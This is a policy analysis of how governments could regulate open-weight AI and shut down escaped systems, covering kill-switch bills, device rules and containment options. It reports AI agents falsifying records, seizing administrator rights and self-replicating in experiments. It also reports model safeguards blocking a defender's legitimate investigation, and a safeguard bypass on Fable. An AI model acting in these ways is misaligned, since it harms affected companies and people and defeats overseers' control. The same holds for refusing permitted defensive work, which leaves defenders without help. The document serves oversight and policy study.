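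Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of this year's Claude models took less than a tenth of the computation Sacks attributes to leading models. The worry about costs is more serious, though a revenue test like California's would address much of it.

Even a threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover the 30-billion-parameter model in the example, and one low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. Exempting companies with little revenue would reduce the burden, but a small company or a university can publish a model that replicates just as well as one from a large company. The November recommendations from the Governor of California call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", but the legislature would still have to decide what a two-person startup must do.

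For now, California can adjust the threshold only by passing another law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department. The department accepted public comments for its first review only until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The comment period ended before the Hugging Face attack and half a year before Kaplan's disclosure.

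Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models and developers the law covers. Kaplan has said that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders often can't. The formula for training computation is simple, but companies rarely publish the numbers that go into it.

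### Weights that anyone can keep

Nolan points out that no company controls where open-weight models run. If the EU ordered a recall, the developer could take down its download page and European websites could remove their copies, but the files people had already downloaded would still work.

Shutdown duties have the same limit. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. But the bill's definition of a full shutdown covered only models under the developer's control. A duty to be able to stop every copy would in effect have banned open weights, because developers can't stop copies that other people have downloaded.

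The reporting rules also fit open-weight models badly, even those above the threshold. One kind of critical safety incident requires unauthorised access to the weights or their unauthorised removal, but everyone is authorised to download published weights. Another requires a model to deceive its own developer, who is not involved when a copy runs on someone else's computer. The remaining kinds are loss of control that injures or kills someone, and catastrophic harm, and the developer might learn of either from the news.

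The Hugging Face attack provides the strongest recent argument for open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company then turned to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). The cybersecurity expert Junade Ali called it "deeply concerning" that a defender had faced such overzealous restrictions.

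GLM-5.2 is also the open-weight model that spread to all eight simulated devices in Anthropic's experiment. Understanding an intrusion takes some of the same abilities as carrying one out, so a rule that kept the model from attackers would have kept it from Hugging Face too.

AI companies could instead give trusted defenders less restricted versions of their private models. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a small number of organisations. This option weakens the argument from Hugging Face's experience but doesn't defeat it, because defenders would still need a company's permission, possibly in the middle of an attack. That company might also own the attacking agents, as OpenAI did in July.

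Soon after the attack, Nvidia, IBM, Cloudflare and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that they argue defenders need both open and closed models. Outside researchers can also study an open model without its developer's consent, as Palisade did when it tested whether Qwen models could copy themselves.

Anthropic did not join the alliance, but Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weight models" and called capable and safe ones a public good. The difficulty is that a model must be shown to be safe before its release, because a mistake cannot be undone afterward. Amodei would rather restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies. That could slow the development of the largest Chinese models but would do little about small ones that run on television boxes.

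### Rules for devices, cloud companies and capabilities

Legislators can also regulate the machines an escaped model would need. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, including smart ovens and television boxes. As adopted in 2024, it takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product. From 11 December 2027, new products must go on the market without known exploitable weaknesses and with secure default settings, and manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

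These rules apply whether the intruder is a criminal, an ordinary worm or an AI agent, so they don't need to define a dangerous model. Critics of Anthropic's experiment objected that its target machines required no password, and the rules should make such easy targets rarer. Faster warnings could also speed up the removal of copies.

However, the December 2027 requirements will not apply to devices already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them, and people keep such devices for years. Zhou and Freeman think small replicators may be possible soon after the end of 2026, well before the requirements start. They also worry about off-brand television boxes, whose makers may be hard for regulators to find. The Act does not protect devices sold only outside Europe, and manufacturers can't fix weaknesses that nobody has found. Ordinary malware usually works only on the kinds of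 device its creators designed it for, but Zhou and Freeman warn that an AI replicator could work out how to attack unfamiliar devices on its own.

Identity checks by cloud companies would work better against large models, because they need data-centre chips. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a rogue agent that rented eight chips would have escaped the check. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rented. The Biden administration did not adopt the rule before leaving office.

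Even that rule would have missed stolen accounts, American front companies and cloud companies abroad. AI systems may also get better at passing identity checks, as the UK's AISI expected, or they may pay a person to open the account. A replicator that runs on hijacked household devices would avoid customer checks altogether because it isn't anyone's customer.

The remaining option is to base the legal threshold on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic data in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on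 the company's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could make things worse, because companies might respond with more reinforcement learning, which OpenAI blames for much of its agents' behaviour.

Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to building new models. Independent evaluators would be involved. Such a rule could cover a small model that replicates well and exempt a large one that doesn't. It would work for open-weight models only if the tests happen before release, and it would miss developers who never test and models that hide their abilities.

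It could also miss abilities that appear later, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model or give it better tools. A test of the weights alone would not have shown how much the small models in Anthropic's experiment gained from their predecessors' notes.

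## Could a government shut down an escaped system?

A government could probably shut down an escaped AI system if all the copies ran in a few data centres that the government could identify and had legal power over. If the copies were on thousands of people's devices, no single order could stop them, because nobody could carry it out. As of December 2026, neither the US nor the UK has a law written to let officials shut down an AI model in an emergency, though legislators in both countries have proposed one.

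A shutdown order would come fairly late in an emergency. Someone first has to notice warning signs, detect the escape and decide how to respond. After the shutdown, people have to make sure no copies are left and repair the damage.

### Warning signs

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a threat in advance and then watch for them. Their report, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes seven indicators:

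- **Scheming:** The system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's.
- **Manipulation:** It exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** It systematically misleads people, including by leaving things out.
- **Self-preservation:** It tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** It obtains access, permissions or human help that nobody has allowed it.
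- **Goal misgeneralisation:** It competently pursues a goal that looked right in training but was not the intended one.
- **Drift:** It gradually becomes less aligned over repeated deployments.

The report also sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the indicators only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in ordinary use, at least three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

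The Hugging Face attack, which came five months after the report, is hard to place on this scale. The agents falsified records, took administrator rights and organised themselves without permission. Those are at least three indicators, and the attack harmed a real company, which suggests level 4, but it happened during a test, which suggests level 1. The scale also assumes that warning signs appear in the laboratory first and in commercial products later, whereas a model that escaped during internal testing could go straight from level 1 to level 5.

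The levels have no legal force, and it is unclear who would act on them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers set escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Governments seem to need practice too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' institute ran two simulated crises and found that policymakers knew little about what loss of control could involve.

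### Detecting the escape

The developer may notice that the weights have left its systems, and the owner of the machines they went to may notice an intruder. Somani and colleagues found that detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Models may also behave differently when tested, and people can modify and run open-weight models with little oversight. Somani and colleagues recommended better information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources, and asked governments to consider mandatory incident reports and protected channels for whistleblowers.

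Some of this has happened since. California, for example, now requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, although its reporting rules would not cover an escape that hurt no one. But Verma argued in December 2026 that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

The July attack supports that argument. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI did not realise they were its own until 20 July. Each company had part of the evidence, and a public body that received reports from both victims and developers might have connected the evidence sooner.

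The UK may be building such a body. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government would establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it understand how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The bill would already require operators of essential services to report serious attacks. The new unit would be much more useful if developers had to report to it as well.

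### Who could give the order

California's November report recommends that the state be able to order AI companies to shut down a system immediately in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. Newsom had asked for advice on a kill switch in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), including whether independent organisations could keep verifying that it worked.

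The summary published by the Governor of California does not name the official who would give the order or specify the number of hours within which a company would have to obey it. The state would also need to hear about the emergency first. The report would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A hundred copies that double every four days, as in the earlier example, would become about 140 after 48 hours and about 1,350 after 15 days.

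None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". An earlier draft of SB 53, the current law, only required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, according to a California Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have the ability to shut down their models.

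A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, but its sponsor, Democrat Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

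Unlike the state reporting laws, the bill would cover an escape that hurt no one. It defines loss of control to include a system gaining access to its own weights without permission. But it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to companies that already offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill therefore probably would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission.

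The testing exclusion might not cover an agent that has entered a stranger's network. The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, as testing in a "controlled environment", and a stranger's network is hardly that. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could rely on those words instead. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends when a test affects anyone who has not agreed to take part.

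In the UK, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar emergency power as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument about access to foreign models, but it is much weaker for copies running in a British data centre, because the government would be switching off the machines themselves.

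The European Commission can already require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power was written for products on the EU market, and the company can comply only for the copies it controls.

### Where an order stops working

| Where the copies run | Who could stop them | What could defeat a shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own machines | The developer | The developer refuses, or doesn't know about every copy |
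| A rented data centre | The company that runs the data centre | Nobody knows which customer's machines to stop, or the data centre is abroad |
| Many owners' devices | Each owner, or police with a court's permission | There are too many owners, and most don't know they have a copy |

**If the system is still on the developer's machines**, a shutdown order only has to reach one company. In 2026, no developer is known to have refused to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI stopped its tests within about a day of learning what its agents had done, so a legal order would have added little. But the company had trouble finding everything it had to stop, and at first overlooked one version of the model. California's proposal that developers demonstrate they can shut down their models would help if the demonstration included finding every copy.

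The closest a government has come to shutting down an AI system was in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The department lifted the controls later that month. This shows that a government can use existing powers to take a commercial model offline quickly, and that the effect may be broader than the order. But the company obeyed, and the models were still on its own systems.

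If copies of an escaped system were running in a rented data centre, ordering the developer to shut them down would achieve nothing, because the developer does not control the machines. The data centre's operator could stop the copies, but it would first need to know which customer was a rogue AI system or a front for one. Shutting down the whole building would stop the copies, but also every other customer's work. The federal bill does not cover a company merely because it rents out machines. American police could seize servers with a warrant, but that would be slow, and the system could move to other machines in the meantime.

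The British proposals come closer to covering this case. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill brings data centres under the UK's network security rules, as a minister explained in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would let regulations give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in them. In February, the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick moved another amendment, which would have let ministers order organisations to remove or disable hardware and software for national security, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). Either power could be used on a British data centre even if the model's developer was foreign.

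If an escaped system is running on many owners' devices, a shutdown order has no obvious recipient. Police can sometimes act in the owners' place. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had obtained a court's permission and deleted Chinese spying software from more than 4,000 American computers. Since a 2016 rule change, a single American judge can authorise such an operation across the country in some computer crime investigations. An escape might not be a crime if nobody intended it, but investigators would seldom know that at the start.

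That operation succeeded because the same command made every copy of the spying software delete itself. An AI system's copies might differ from each other and might respond to the clean-up. The police would also need a safe way to reach each kind of device, and a mistake could break thousands of people's devices. A government could speed up the removal of scattered copies, but the clean-up would be long, and it could not shut them all down at once.

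### Disconnecting networks and power

If removal is too slow, a government could try to cut off what the copies need. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the infrastructure an out-of-control system would depend on as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, and grades possible responses by severity. Class 0 includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Class 1 includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. Class 2 includes shutting down the electricity supply, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent something worse.

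The framework also treats accidents differently from systems that intentionally work against human control. If automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise, a circuit-breaker can stop them automatically, as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. For a system that intentionally resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, which officials keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

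The distinction is useful, but OpenAI's agents fit it only partly. They were trying to pass a test and had no known plan to defeat human control, which makes the attack look like an accident. But they also adapted to obstacles, as an adversary would. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had misused and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A circuit-breaker designed for quick resetting would have given them another chance. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap. Officials may never establish whether a system intends harm, so they would do better to ask whether it adapts to obstacles, which they can observe.

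Class 1 and Class 2 measures could easily do more damage than the escape. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe, and that losing power could affect life-support equipment. Disconnecting networks would also hamper the people removing the copies, who use the same networks to share information and send software updates.

The benefit would be limited too, because disconnection stops copies from spreading but does not remove them. In the earlier example, removing 20% of the copies each day took about 195 days to reduce them from 18,000 to a hundred. Even if disconnection stopped all copying, this would take 26 days at the same removal rate. Few countries could manage 26 days without the internet, and a few hundred copies that mostly used other people's computing power would not justify asking them to.

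A drastic measure would be most effective early, when there are few copies, but that is also when officials have the least evidence that they need it. Gruetzemacher proposes making drastic measures less damaging in advance, for example with backup power and more secure supplies of food and medicine, so that officials would be more willing to use them. These preparations would also help in an ordinary cyberattack or a natural disaster, so they are worth making even if no AI system ever escapes. He also suggests that they might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but this is much more speculative because it assumes that the system weighs its chances accurately and has a reason to wait.

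### How emergency powers could be misused

A government could use the power to switch off AI models, or the threat of doing so, to punish a company that had criticised it or to help a competitor. Governments have cut off the internet during protests, as Iran did in 2019, and a power to disconnect networks in an AI emergency could be misused in the same way.

The AI Kill Switch Act has some protections against this. The response must be proportionate, the secretary must report to Congress, and a company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, though the order stays in force in the meantime. A company can first ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as denied if the secretary does not answer within five days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. British emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, by contrast, lapse after 30 days at most,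 and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week.

The bill's broad trigger is a greater danger. It defines loss of control as an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover minor errors, such as an agent ordering too much lettuce. The secretary could then order the company to suspend particular users who pose a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The proportionality requirement should prevent the worst abuses, but a court might not rule on it for weeks. Limiting the trigger to copied weights, resistance to shutdown and serious harm would remove much of the danger and still cover an escape.

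If opponents of emergency powers succeed in blocking them, officials may still act using other laws. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which were not written for AI emergencies. A narrow law with a clear trigger and an expiry date might restrain a government more than leaving it to improvise.

States and the federal government may also disagree about who is in charge. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in incident reporting and some other areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection. If the original wording passed, California might be able to order a shutdown but unable to require the early reports it would need to decide when to do so.

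### Recovery and help from abroad

Gruetzemacher says officials must eliminate the threat before they lift containment, because otherwise the surviving copies can start again. Some might lie dormant on ordinary devices. Investigators would also have to look for anything the system left behind, such as access keys. In July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights with keys left by agents running on another model. The federal bill would make companies preserve the model's weights and records for investigators and would let inspectors confirm a shutdown, but it has no procedure for deciding when a model may run again.

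The owners of the affected machines would do most of the repair work and might then try to recover their costs from the developer. Governments may sue too. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks.

Copies could spread abroad before a government began to respond. In Palisade's demonstration, a model that started in Canada reached the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. The UK's proposed rules would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. Under those rules, British officials could warn Canada, the United States and Finland, but not India.

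A country can claim powers beyond its borders, but it usually needs another government's help to use them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a clause proposed in October would let the UK inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A company that sells to British customers might cooperate to keep them, but a data centre owner who has unknowingly rented machines to a rogue AI system might have no business in Britain and so lack that reason to cooperate.

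The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, is a partial model for urgent help between governments. It requires its members to keep a contact point open day and night, mainly so that police can preserve and obtain evidence. Neither China nor Russia has joined. An equivalent for escaped AI systems would need an agreed definition of an escape, so that a warning from one country triggered action in another. Each country would also need a law that let it stop copies on its territory at another country's request.

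Trust would be harder to arrange, because the requesting country might have to reveal how its most capable model works so that the other country could search for copies in data centres that held its own secrets. Gruetzemacher notes that without such cooperation, containing a system established worldwide would require violating other countries' sovereignty. If a government broke into foreign data centres to delete an AI system, it would look much like any other attacker to the country that owned them.
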